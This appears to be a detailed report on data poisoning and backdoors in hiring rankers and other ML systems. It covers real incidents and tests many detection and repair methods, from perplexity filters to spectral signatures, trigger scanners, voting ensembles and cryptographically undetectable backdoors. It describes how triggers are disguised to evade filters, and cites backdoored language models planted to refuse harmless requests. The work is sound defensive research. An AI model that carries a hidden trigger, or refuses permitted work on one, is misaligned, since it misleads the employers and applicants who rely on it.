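Amazon's recruiting model, the best-known skewed hiring model, learned its preference for men from past hiring, not from an attacker. The AI Incident Database classifies the case as unintentional in its entry *Amazon’s Experimental Hiring Tool Allegedly Displayed Gender Bias in Candidate Rankings*.

Reuters reported that the team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from old resumes. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, since these did little to distinguish applicants. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, much as the poisoned language model rejected Stanford graduates.

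It isn't clear whether Amazon's recruiters ever really used this system. Amazon said they never used it to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they looked at its recommendations. Reuters' sources said recruiters never relied on its rankings alone. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the end the results looked almost random, so it would be hard to work out how much damage the preference for men did by itself.

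Amazon noticed the problem by 2015, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from five people who spoke anonymously. Without them, the case might never have become public.

### Poisoning of spam and malware filters

Attackers have tried to poison other kinds of screening systems in use. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described how advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping Gmail's filter would learn to let similar messages through. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so this is a first-hand account, but he doesn't say that any of the attempts changed what the filter let through.

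The spammers controlled both the messages and their labels, as someone with fake candidate and employer accounts on a job platform would. Bursztein also describes people using feedback to hurt a competitor or an enemy. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down app store rankings. Bursztein classes this as data poisoning, though bad ratings can lower an app's position without any model learning from them.

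The clearest case of an attack that worked was against Microsoft. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus products began to flag three harmless programs as malware, including the installer for a Brother printer, according to Jia and Batchelder's *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. Hundreds of thousands of customers had problems, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct the errors. Its investigation found that attackers had fed hundreds of crafted files into its automated systems the day before. Jia and Batchelder write only of "automated systems", which could mean fixed rules rather than trained models, so this may not have been data poisoning in the strict sense.

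It also happened more than once. Seven months later, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, told other antivirus companies that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspicious reports every month. They warned that attackers were exploiting the way the companies shared samples. A hiring vendor that pools its customers' records could have a similar weakness.

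A third case involved VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files and antivirus companies share their findings. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of ransomware files with the same compile time. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used a program to rewrite one original file into many variants. Some variants couldn't run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware. *added VirusTotal case-study*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee and concludes that the files poisoned the data that models use to recognise this ransomware. That is plausible, but neither entry reports how much worse any model became. Nobody seems to know who uploaded the files or why.

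The targets in these cases had security staff who expected attacks, and at Microsoft the damage was obvious, because customers complain quickly when antivirus software blocks their printer. A resume ranker lacks both advantages. A recruiter who sees a mediocre candidate in sixth place will probably just move on to the seventh.

### Why the absence of cases is weak evidence

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing a problem and making it public. The AI Incident Database's Amazon entry is based on 34 press reports, and the OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from the news, so a poisoned ranker that nobody had written about would not appear in either.

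Few outsiders could notice a hiring system that had been skewed this way. Privacy International could submit CVs to the two platforms it tested, but found almost no explanation of how they scored them. It also found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs left out obvious information. An outsider couldn't tell from the scores alone whether an attacker had caused this. A more likely explanation is that language models prefer their own writing, as Xu and Li found.

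It is also hard to say what an unpoisoned ranking should look like. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, three models judged the same 463 pairs of candidates and jobs without any manipulation, and one accepted 80% while another accepted 20%. Human annotators often disagreed too. All three gave the same yes-or-no answer on only 41% of 61 pairs. With this much disagreement, a backdoor that helps a few people would be very hard to notice.

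A rare trigger makes the skew even harder to detect. In the earlier example of the certificate seller, the planted preference raised the number of customers who reached the recruiter from 2 to 10 in a year with ten openings, an average of less than one extra resume per opening in a list of 20. The applicants who lost those places would have no way of knowing. The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case complain that they couldn't even see or dispute the reports the company produced about them.

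A vendor that discovered poisoned data would have good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could alarm customers and invite claims from rejected applicants, while retraining the model on clean data might fix the problem without outsiders finding out. Antivirus companies had more reason to talk because they exchange samples, so one company's poisoned files could end up in another's products.

How much the lack of known cases means depends on how often a case would become public. If only one poisoned ranker in 50 ever became public, 34 could be in use and there would still be about a 50% chance of hearing about none (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). If half became public, five poisoned rankers would produce at least one known case 97% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figure, but the secrecy around Amazon's model suggests it is closer to the low end.

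There are also reasons to think poisoning by applicants really is rare. Hiding a list of skills in a resume takes a few minutes and might help with the next application, while poisoning might take years and help someone else. The hireEZ data are consistent with this, since Zhang and colleagues found only crude, readable text and none of the machine-optimised strings that researchers use in laboratory attacks. Their count doesn't cover insiders or vendors, who can alter records or a model without submitting a resume.

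## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

Suppose an insider at the logistics company adds the Corvane certificate to 50 of its 10,000 old applications and marks all 50 "interviewed". Recruiters interviewed about 2.5% of the honest applicants, as in the retraining example, so the file contains about 250 true "interviewed" labels and 50 false ones. The company wants to find the 50 before it trains a new ranker. A simple word count would reveal them immediately, but some more elaborate methods could miss them.

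*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences examine or repair the finished model, while fewer than 5% act before training. Some ways of checking data need a trained model, but the company can train a temporary one, use it to inspect the files and then discard it.

### Records of where the data came from

The company can keep a record of who supplied each file, when it arrived and who has changed it since. It can also compare the training data with an old backup, or with records the insider may not control, such as the recruiters' calendars. An applicant marked "interviewed" who appears in nobody's calendar is suspicious, whatever the resume contains. This check would probably catch the insider, and the company can do it without knowing what poisoned examples look like.

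Checking where examples came from doesn't help when the records are accurate. The certificate seller's 40 customers are real people who applied for real jobs, and recruiters made every decision about them. For a downloaded dataset, the records may only go back to the stranger who published it. The hashes that Carlini and colleagues examined have a similar limit, because an image that matches its hash may already have been untrustworthy when the hash was recorded.

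### Searching for words tied to one label

A backdoor with a fixed trigger word leaves a pattern that anyone can count:

1. List every word and short phrase in the resumes.
2. Count the resumes that contain each one, and how many of those are labelled "interviewed".
3. Compare that share with the overall interview rate, which is 3% here (300 of 10,000).
4. Have a person read the entries that differ most.

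A common measure of the difference is

z = (share − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the overall rate and n is the number of resumes that contain the word. A z above 3 or so is unusual for any one word. All the counts in this table are invented:

| Word or phrase | Resumes | Labelled "interviewed" | Expected | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Excel | 1,000 | 35 | 30 | 0.9 |
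| A genuine planning qualification | 60 | 12 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| A rare misspelling | 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 8.0 |

The misspelling gets a high z by luck. If 20,000 words each appear in exactly two resumes, about 18 of them will appear only in "interviewed" files by chance. The company can avoid most of these false alarms by ignoring words that appear in fewer than five resumes. "Corvane" would then be at or near the top of the list, and a quick search would show that no such certificate exists.

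The seller's slower attack is much harder to spot. After the first year, 8 of the 40 customers were labeled "interviewed", compared with the 1 expected from the overall rate of 2.5%. This gives a z-score of 7.1, slightly below the genuine qualification's. Strong applicants hold both qualifications, so the counts can't show which one is bogus.

The search also fails if the trigger is something other than a word, such as a biblical style or a grammatical pattern. Targeted poisoning without a trigger may leave only a faint pattern spread over many ordinary words. Text for training word embeddings has no labels, so a defender can only watch how often words appear. Schuster and colleagues point out that new words appear on public sites all the time. Their resume-search attacks raised the count of an existing target word by at most 13%.

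### Removing improbable text

Planted text is often clumsy, so a defender can use a language model to measure each passage's perplexity, or how unpredictable it is, and discard the passages that score highest. Schuster and colleagues tested this on 2 million sentences from Twitter. Filtering with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, removed 80% of their planted word sequences, along with 20% of the real text.

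They then disguised the sequences, either by adding "and" between words or by building them from short runs of words that already occurred in the data. They also made the filter much stricter, so that it discarded every sentence with above-median perplexity, which was half the corpus. An attack counted as successful if the made-up word ranked under 10 among the target word's neighbours.

| Disguise | Successful before the filter | Successful after it | Text the filter must discard to remove 80% of the planted sequences |
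|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 25% | 20% |
| "And" between words (the better of two versions) | 70% | 40% | 66% |
| Runs of words from real tweets | 90% | 85% | 70% |

The 85% figure represents 17 of only 20 target words. The best disguise also needed about twice as much planted text as the original attack, but losing half the corpus barely affected it.

Newer tests on language models give similar results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a perplexity filter set to flag at most 5% of the clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none in two others. Flagging 5% of the data at random would have caught more. The filter did badly because the poisoned texts were easier to predict than the clean ones.

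*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The best set-up found 39% of the poisoned examples, but nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. Five of the ten set-ups found none, and the judge found 4%. The attack was meant to make a model leak its training data and had no trigger, so its examples looked like ordinary mathematics questions and answers.

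Another approach, called ONION, deletes single words that make a text much less predictable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on inputs to models that were already poisoned. With rare tokens as triggers, ONION lowered the attack success rate from 85% to 6% on one set of questions, but only from 99% to 91% on another. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 to 25 percentage points across the tests. Accuracy in ranking resumes would probably fall at least as much, because resumes are full of surnames, product names and names of small employers to which a language model assigns low probability.

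The company could instead have a language model rewrite every resume before training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested this kind of defense by having three models paraphrase poisoned questions. Paraphrasing removed all of the rare tokens and almost all of the invisible characters, but a trigger based on the question's topic survived at least 99.5% of the time. A rewritten resume still has to list the applicant's qualifications, so the Corvane line would most likely survive too.

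### Removing examples with a high loss

Poisoned examples with false labels contradict what the model learns from the rest of the data. Wan and colleagues therefore suggested training for a few passes over the data and discarding the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that models learn the intended task faster than the planted trigger.

In the toy ranker, whether a filter for high-loss examples catches the poisoned resumes depends on when it runs. At the start of training, the model gives each poisoned resume a 12% chance of an interview, so its loss is −log(0.12), or about 2.1. By the end, the model has learned the trigger and the loss is only 0.09. The loss stays at 2.1 for a weak, honest applicant whom a recruiter unexpectedly interviewed. An early filter would therefore remove both kinds of resume, while a late one would remove only the honest applicant's.

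Al Mamun and colleagues tried this filter on 10,000 chatbot training examples, 100 of which taught the model to refuse harmless requests. After six passes through the data, they discarded the 5,000 examples with the highest loss. That removed 48 of the poisoned examples, while discarding 5,000 at random would have removed about 50. The other 52 remained in a dataset half the size, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.04%. The researchers suspect that the refusals had ordinary losses because the model already knew how to refuse.

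In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the poisoned examples had lower losses than the honest ones after just two passes. In two of the three tasks, loss separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the filter would have discarded the honest examples because it removes those with high losses. The paper suggests discarding the lowest-loss examples instead, which would have worked on those two tasks. It would not have helped Al Mamun's team, whose poisoned examples were split almost evenly between the high-loss and low-loss halves. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which half to discard from, and discarding the lowest-loss resumes from an honest file would remove the ranker's clearest examples.

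Companies may filter training data by loss for reasons other than finding poisoned examples. Yu and colleagues did so to remove their ranker's hardest cases, which cut the data from about 11,700 files to 4,300. If 50 poisoned resumes survived a cut like that, the poisoning rate would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%.

### Looking for a separate group inside the model

A backdoored ranker relies heavily on the certificate, so resumes that name it may form a distinct group in the model's internal representations even if they look ordinary to a reader. Activation clustering splits the representations of all examples with the same label into two clusters. If one cluster is much smaller or tighter than the other, the defender treats it as suspect.

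Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example an outlier score instead:

1. Train a temporary model on all the data.
2. Take the internal representations R(x) of all the examples with one label, and compute their average, R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
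6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, then train a new model on what is left.

Suppose that, among the 300 files labelled "interviewed", the 250 clean ones average 0 in one direction and the 50 poisoned ones average 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The overall average is 1, so a typical clean file scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and a typical poisoned file scores (6 − 1)² = 25. Removing the 75 highest-scoring files would catch nearly all the poisoned ones, but it would also remove about 25 of the 250 clean ones.

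The method depends on v pointing towards the poison. In this example, the variance in the certificate's direction is 6. With only 5 poisoned files, it would be about 1.7. If honest candidates differ in seniority with a variance of 3, v would then point towards seniority, and the company would throw out its most unusually senior or junior successes. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if

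(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the label's examples and σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. For 50 of 300 files, the averages must be at least 6σ apart. For 5 of 255, the figure is about 17.5σ.

In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, removing the flagged images brought the backdoor's success to within 1% of the rate for a clean model. Later tests are less encouraging. *RPP* (2026) compares detectors on a simple attack with a visible patch (BadNets) and a clean-label attack (Narcissus):

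| Method | BadNets: poison found | BadNets: honest examples flagged | Narcissus: poison found | Narcissus: honest examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| ASSET, a newer method | 89.9% | 17.8% | 92.1% | 4.3% |

Activation clustering did worse than chance against Narcissus. ASSET did well on both attacks but found only 53% of the poisoned examples in another, Sleeper Agent. Even with the best result's false-alarm rate of 2.8%, the detector would flag about 280 of the 9,950 honest resumes, and someone at the company would have to read the flagged files to separate them from the 49 poisoned ones.

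Finding most of the poisoned examples may not be enough. Abad and colleagues re-tested about 15 defences on images and found that one of them, spectral signatures, often preserved ordinary accuracy but left the backdoor working. One likely reason is that a few missed examples can sustain a backdoor. A detector that finds 93% of 750 poisoned images still misses about 50.

Metasift, which checks the data before training, was the only defence in those re-tests that handled the million-plus photographs of ImageNet-1K. It cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%. On a smaller dataset, however, it stopped the Narcissus attack only by reducing accuracy below 10%.

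Zhao and colleagues developed a check for language models that doesn't compare examples with each other. It looks at each example's gradient, the change to the weights that the example calls for, and measures how evenly that change is spread over k separate directions:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

where p_j is direction j's share of the total. Honest examples tend to concentrate on a few directions, while poisoned ones spread over more, because they teach the normal task and the planted response together. With 10% of the data poisoned, the check found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of question set and attack. On one of the question sets, though, only a little over half of what it flagged was poisoned.

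All those attacks ended the answer with the same invitation to click a link, which is a large change to the output, but a ranker's poisoned label may be a single word. By default the check uses the gradient of the model's last layer, and for a one-word answer that gradient has only one direction. H would then be zero for every resume, poisoned or not. The check might work with another layer, but that would need testing on a ranker.

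### Tracing a decision back to the training data

If a recruiter wonders why Mara is in sixth place, the company can use influence functions. These estimate how a prediction would change if the model were retrained without a particular training example. The company can rank all 10,000 files by their estimated influence on Mara's score and read the top 50.

In the toy ranker, this would work perfectly, because only the poisoned resumes affect the certificate's weight. But removing one of the 50 lowers a weak candidate's chance of an interview by only 0.14 percentage points, since the other 49 still support the backdoor. Removing all 50 lowers it by 79 points, from 91% to 12%, which is far more than 50 times the effect of removing one (7 points). The company should therefore look at what the most influential files have in common and not expect any single file to stand out.

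Results in language models are less clear. In a controlled test, *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the most influential examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for. An example can rank highly because it shares some other feature with the query. For Mara, the list might include honest resumes from the same university. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents a method that also scores individual words in the training text, which would make a repeated certificate easier to notice.

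Unlike the word search, tracing has to start from a suspicious decision, so someone must first doubt that Mara belongs in the top 20.

### Why no check can work without assumptions

Each method that examines the contents of the data assumes something about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that such assumptions are unavoidable. They pasted hats onto some photographs of cats in a training set and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to label other things as cats when they had hats on. Nothing in the poisoned data was false or even very strange, so a detector that flagged these images would also have to flag unaltered photographs of cats in hats.

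The same effect can occur without an attacker, as with the tennis ball in ImageNet. A detector that uses only the data cannot distinguish a planted association from an identical natural one.

Khaddaj's team also examined how common defences fail when their assumptions are wrong. Clustering fails if an attacker designs poisoned examples that don't form a separate group. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, so they fail on larger ones such as a hat. Some assume that poisoned examples don't help the model learn its normal task, but poisoned examples with correct labels can help.

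Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with a feature when k training examples contain it, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the output starts low and ends high. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one instead.

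The researchers tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data. After they removed the most suspicious examples, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85%, almost the same as on ordinary images. With activation clustering, it was as low as 11%. The new method initially failed on one attack that had poisoned 5% of the data. A random half of the data still contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, just as removing one of 50 resumes hardly affects the toy ranker. The method worked on this attack when the researchers used smaller random samples.

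An employer could not realistically train 100,000 versions of a language model. The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature could also fail in hiring. A genuine licence that almost guarantees an interview might be a stronger feature than the Corvane certificate, and the method would then remove the licence holders' resumes.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the argument, and later evidence mostly supports it. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested defences against a poisoning attack on malware detectors and found they gave only limited protection. Most of the defences relied on poisoned files looking abnormal, but the attack used valid programs that resembled normal ones.

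The practical way to find poisoned examples is to check them against information from outside the training data. The resumes can't show whether the Corvane certificate is real, but the company can ask who issues it. This wouldn't work in every case, since the seller could set up a real course with an easy exam.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

A company can also limit the damage without finding the poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, so adding an example doesn't move the others. Each poisoned example can therefore affect only one model's vote.

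Suppose the company splits its 10,000 files into 101 parts, and 70 models vote to reject Mara while 31 vote to interview her. Rejection leads by 39. Each poisoned file could, at worst, switch one vote and cut the lead by 2. Nineteen files could cut it to 1, and a twentieth could reverse the decision. In general, a result withstands any k changes to the training data if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

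This holds for any attack, including ones nobody has thought of. Withstanding 50 poisoned files, however, requires a lead of at least 101, so all 101 models must agree.

The guarantee covers yes-or-no decisions, but it extends to ranking applicants by number of votes. One corrupted model could add a vote for Mara and take one from a rival, so k poisoned files can change the gap between two applicants by at most 2k votes. That would protect the order of applicants whose vote totals are far apart, but not of those with close totals around 20th place.

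Splitting the data this way leaves each model with little to learn from. With 101 parts, each model would train on about 99 resumes, only two or three of them from people who got interviews. Using fewer parts would give better models but a weaker guarantee. Voting also suppresses rare honest information. If 20 strong applicants hold a genuine specialist qualification, at most 20 of the 101 models will train on a resume that lists it, and the others can outvote them. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly object that many features a model needs appear in only a few examples.

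The guarantee covers more when the task is easier. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Deep Partition Aggregation* could guarantee at least half of the test results against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, it could do so against only nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the share of guaranteed results by up to 4.77% with no loss of accuracy, a useful but small gain. Hiring records are far noisier than either set of images, so the models would disagree more often and the winning answer would have a smaller lead.

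*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models that write text or call software tools. Some of its guarantees for tool calls hold when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the training data, or 50 resumes in 10,000. Voting also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, so it can help even beyond the limits of the formal guarantee. But every model has to process every input. With 101 models and 400 applicants, the company would need 40,400 scores to fill one job, which takes little compute with a small ranker but a lot with a large language model.

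## Can a trained model be checked and repaired?

Suppose the logistics company buys its ranker from a vendor and receives a file of weights but none of the training data. The company can't count words in old applications or ask who supplied them. It can examine only the file and the scores the ranker gives.

### Searching for the trigger

In the toy ranker, the company could list the words by weight and find "Corvane" near the top. A neural network has no such list, so researchers search for inputs that set the backdoor off. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, works in four steps:

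1. Choose one of the model's possible answers, such as "speed limit".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model give this answer for almost any picture.
3. Repeat this for every other answer.
4. Flag any answer whose patch is much smaller than the rest, because a backdoor makes its answer unusually easy to reach.

A ranker trained on "interviewed" and "not interviewed" has only two answers, too few for one to stand out. Searching for a trigger is also harder in text. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), such methods may work on classifiers with few answers but struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. If a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary splits "Corvane" into three tokens, there are about 33 trillion three-token combinations to try.

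The Microsoft team narrowed the search by making the model reveal candidates. They found that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned examples especially well and will often repeat them. Their scanner works like this:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it picks words.
2. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
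3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions, and compute a loss for each piece.
4. Take the ten pieces with the lowest loss and see whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The loss for a candidate x, averaged over the questions, is

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how strongly the words of the question draw on the candidate, H is the model's uncertainty about its answer (with adjustments for empty or repetitive answers), and D is the scaled log-probability of the answer it would normally give. A real trigger tends to make all three low. The model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more certain of what to write, and abandons its usual answer.

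Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a trigger. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The team had planted the same trigger and reply in 39 of the 41 models, so the tests covered few different triggers and replies. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%.

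The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

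Triggers without fixed wording are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's freely generated text would reveal a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested the scanner's starting assumption, not all four steps. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers based on meaning when the planted behaviour is already known. An employer is partly in that position because it knows to look for undeserved high scores. However, the team reported only preliminary results and has stopped working on the problem.

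The scanner would need changes before it could check a ranker. Its first step requires a model that writes text, which rules out rankers that only produce embeddings. A language-model screener could go through all four steps, but if it normally answers with just a number, its uncertainty is already low and a further drop would reveal less. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

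### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also check a model by examining the numbers inside it while it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input, each picked at random, the probe scored the triggered one higher over 99% of the time. The researchers had fitted the probe using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

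A probe like this could flag Mara's resume when it arrives. It would be less useful for checking a new ranker, because the company has no resume that names the certificate. Bullwinkel and colleagues also object to such probes in general on this ground, because they consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have inputs that trigger the backdoor.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested a detector of this type on their refusal poisoning, the attack that made a resume screener reject Stanford graduates. They trained the detector on 400 benign and 400 malicious examples from Llama 2 7B. Half the malicious examples contained the trigger "BadMagic", and the other half were planted refusals to answer questions about men. They then tested it on similar models, including one that refused questions about the Democratic Party, but not on the resume screener itself. One version of the detector used the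 strength of the neurons' activity, and the other counted active neurons.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Accuracy from strength of activity | Accuracy from count of active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discussing OpenAI" as trigger, changed answers | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| "BadMagic" as trigger, changed answers | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" as trigger, safety training bypassed | 2% | 100% | 99.9% |
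| "BadMagic" as trigger, safety training bypassed | 10% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Refusals about the Democratic Party | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Refusals about the Democratic Party | 10% | 13% | 8% |

The last two rows probably don't show accuracy in the usual sense. The test had 100 benign and 100 refused prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 50%. The paper also reports F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.23. F1 combines the share of poisoned prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector would get about these scores if it caught 5% to 13% of the refused prompts and raised no false alarms. On this reading, the detector missed nearly all the planted refusals.

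Al Mamun and colleagues give two reasons for the detector's failure. It had no information about which topic the attacker had chosen, so it couldn't distinguish a planted refusal from a normal response. They also argue that planting a refusal changes the model very little, because the model can already refuse requests.

Neither reason is well established. The detector hadn't trained on "Discussing OpenAI" as a trigger either, yet it caught almost every prompt containing it. Unlike the refusal attack, the standard attacks used a fixed phrase instead of a topic as the trigger, and they planted something other than a refusal. Testing a fixed phrase that causes refusals would help show which difference mattered. The training data may also have made the task harder. Half the benign examples came from safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so the detector probably learned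 that many refusals are normal.

A screener backdoored to give high scores might be easier to catch, but the evidence from graders is discouraging. Tong and colleagues tried three detectors on answers sent to their poisoned grader. One, which looks for words that abruptly change the model's internal state, caught none of the answers containing the rare word "cf" and flagged 20% of the clean ones. ONION, which looks for improbable words, caught 94% of the answers with "cf" but flagged 82.5% of the clean ones.

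The remaining detector used another language model to look for grades that contradicted the grader's written explanation. It flagged 26% of the answers with "cf" and 77.5% of the clean ones. However, the model was supposed to answer "yes" when the explanation and grade conflict, and the examples in its prompt wrongly show "yes" when they agree. If the model followed the examples, the results are reversed, and the check caught about 74% of the triggered answers with 22.5% false alarms. The test is worth repeating with a correct prompt, because many resume screeners also explain their scores.

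Finding the part of the model that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to turn the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly without controlling the output language, but suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

### Classifying an adapter by its weights

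If the vendor supplies an adapter, the company can examine its weights without running the model. PEFTGuard trains a classifier on a large collection of clean and poisoned adapters, then uses it to predict whether a new adapter is poisoned.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the classifier on ten adapters with planted refusals, made with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 12%. Its training set already included refusal adapters with other targets. It still classified all ten as clean, though it correctly flagged every adapter poisoned in more familiar ways. With only ten adapters tested, the classifier might actually catch as many as a quarter of them in general use. Even so, an employer could learn little about this particular attack from a clean result.

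### Changing one detail at a time

The company can also change one detail of a resume, leave the rest alone and compare the two scores. The Stanford experiment measured its effect this way, and the method works even when the vendor keeps the weights secret.

Suppose the ranker has a planted preference for the small university in the toy example. The company takes 100 weak resumes and lists the 300 universities that its applicants most often attended, including this one. It puts each university into each resume in turn, which takes 30,000 scores. If the company also tried some invented certificates, the toy ranker would give these results:

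| Detail placed in the 100 weak resumes | Average chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| Any of the other 299 universities | 12% |
| The small university | 71% |
| An invented certificate with no planted effect | 12% |
| The Corvane certificate | 91% |

Corvane has the largest effect in the table, but the company would have to think of the name before testing it. The company can easily get a complete list of universities, but there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, and it has no reason to try this one. The method therefore finds a planted preference for something real much more easily than one for something the attacker made up.

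A real ranker's scores would also shift a little with any edit. If a typical edit moved a score by 0.5 at random, the average over 100 resumes would be off by about 0.05. The small university's effect of 2.88 would still be obvious. The result wouldn't show why the preference exists, since a model can also learn to favour a university from honest records.

The company is more likely to find Corvane once somebody uses it. For each of the 20 resumes the ranker sends to the recruiter, the company can delete one line at a time and score the resume again. With 40 lines per resume, this takes 800 extra scores per opening. Most of these deletions would barely change Mara's rank, but deleting the certificate would send her from 6th place back to 180th. Deleting a genuine licence could have a similar effect, so someone would have to look up the certificate.

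An attacker can get around both tests. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that work only when two or more triggers appear together. If the ranker needed both the certificate and a particular phrase, inserting either one alone would not activate the backdoor. The deletion test would still work, because removing either trigger turns the backdoor off. But if the certificate alone is enough and Mara mentions it on two lines, deleting one line leaves the trigger in place. A trigger based on writing style may not depend on any single line.

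### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Some backdoors could escape every practical check of the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a backdoor and sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The certificate seller's business is much the same, except that the outside firm trains the model itself.

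One of their constructions uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key can only check them. The firm builds the public-key check into the model, which behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the secret key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

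Someone who could read this model's weights might notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it. A company that received a signed resume might also notice that changing almost anything in the signed text makes the score drop.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The firm uses unpoisoned data and the agreed training method, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the two apart would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it doesn't cover language models, whose training adjusts all the layers. However, Kaneko (2026) reports in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*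 that Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how to write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer.

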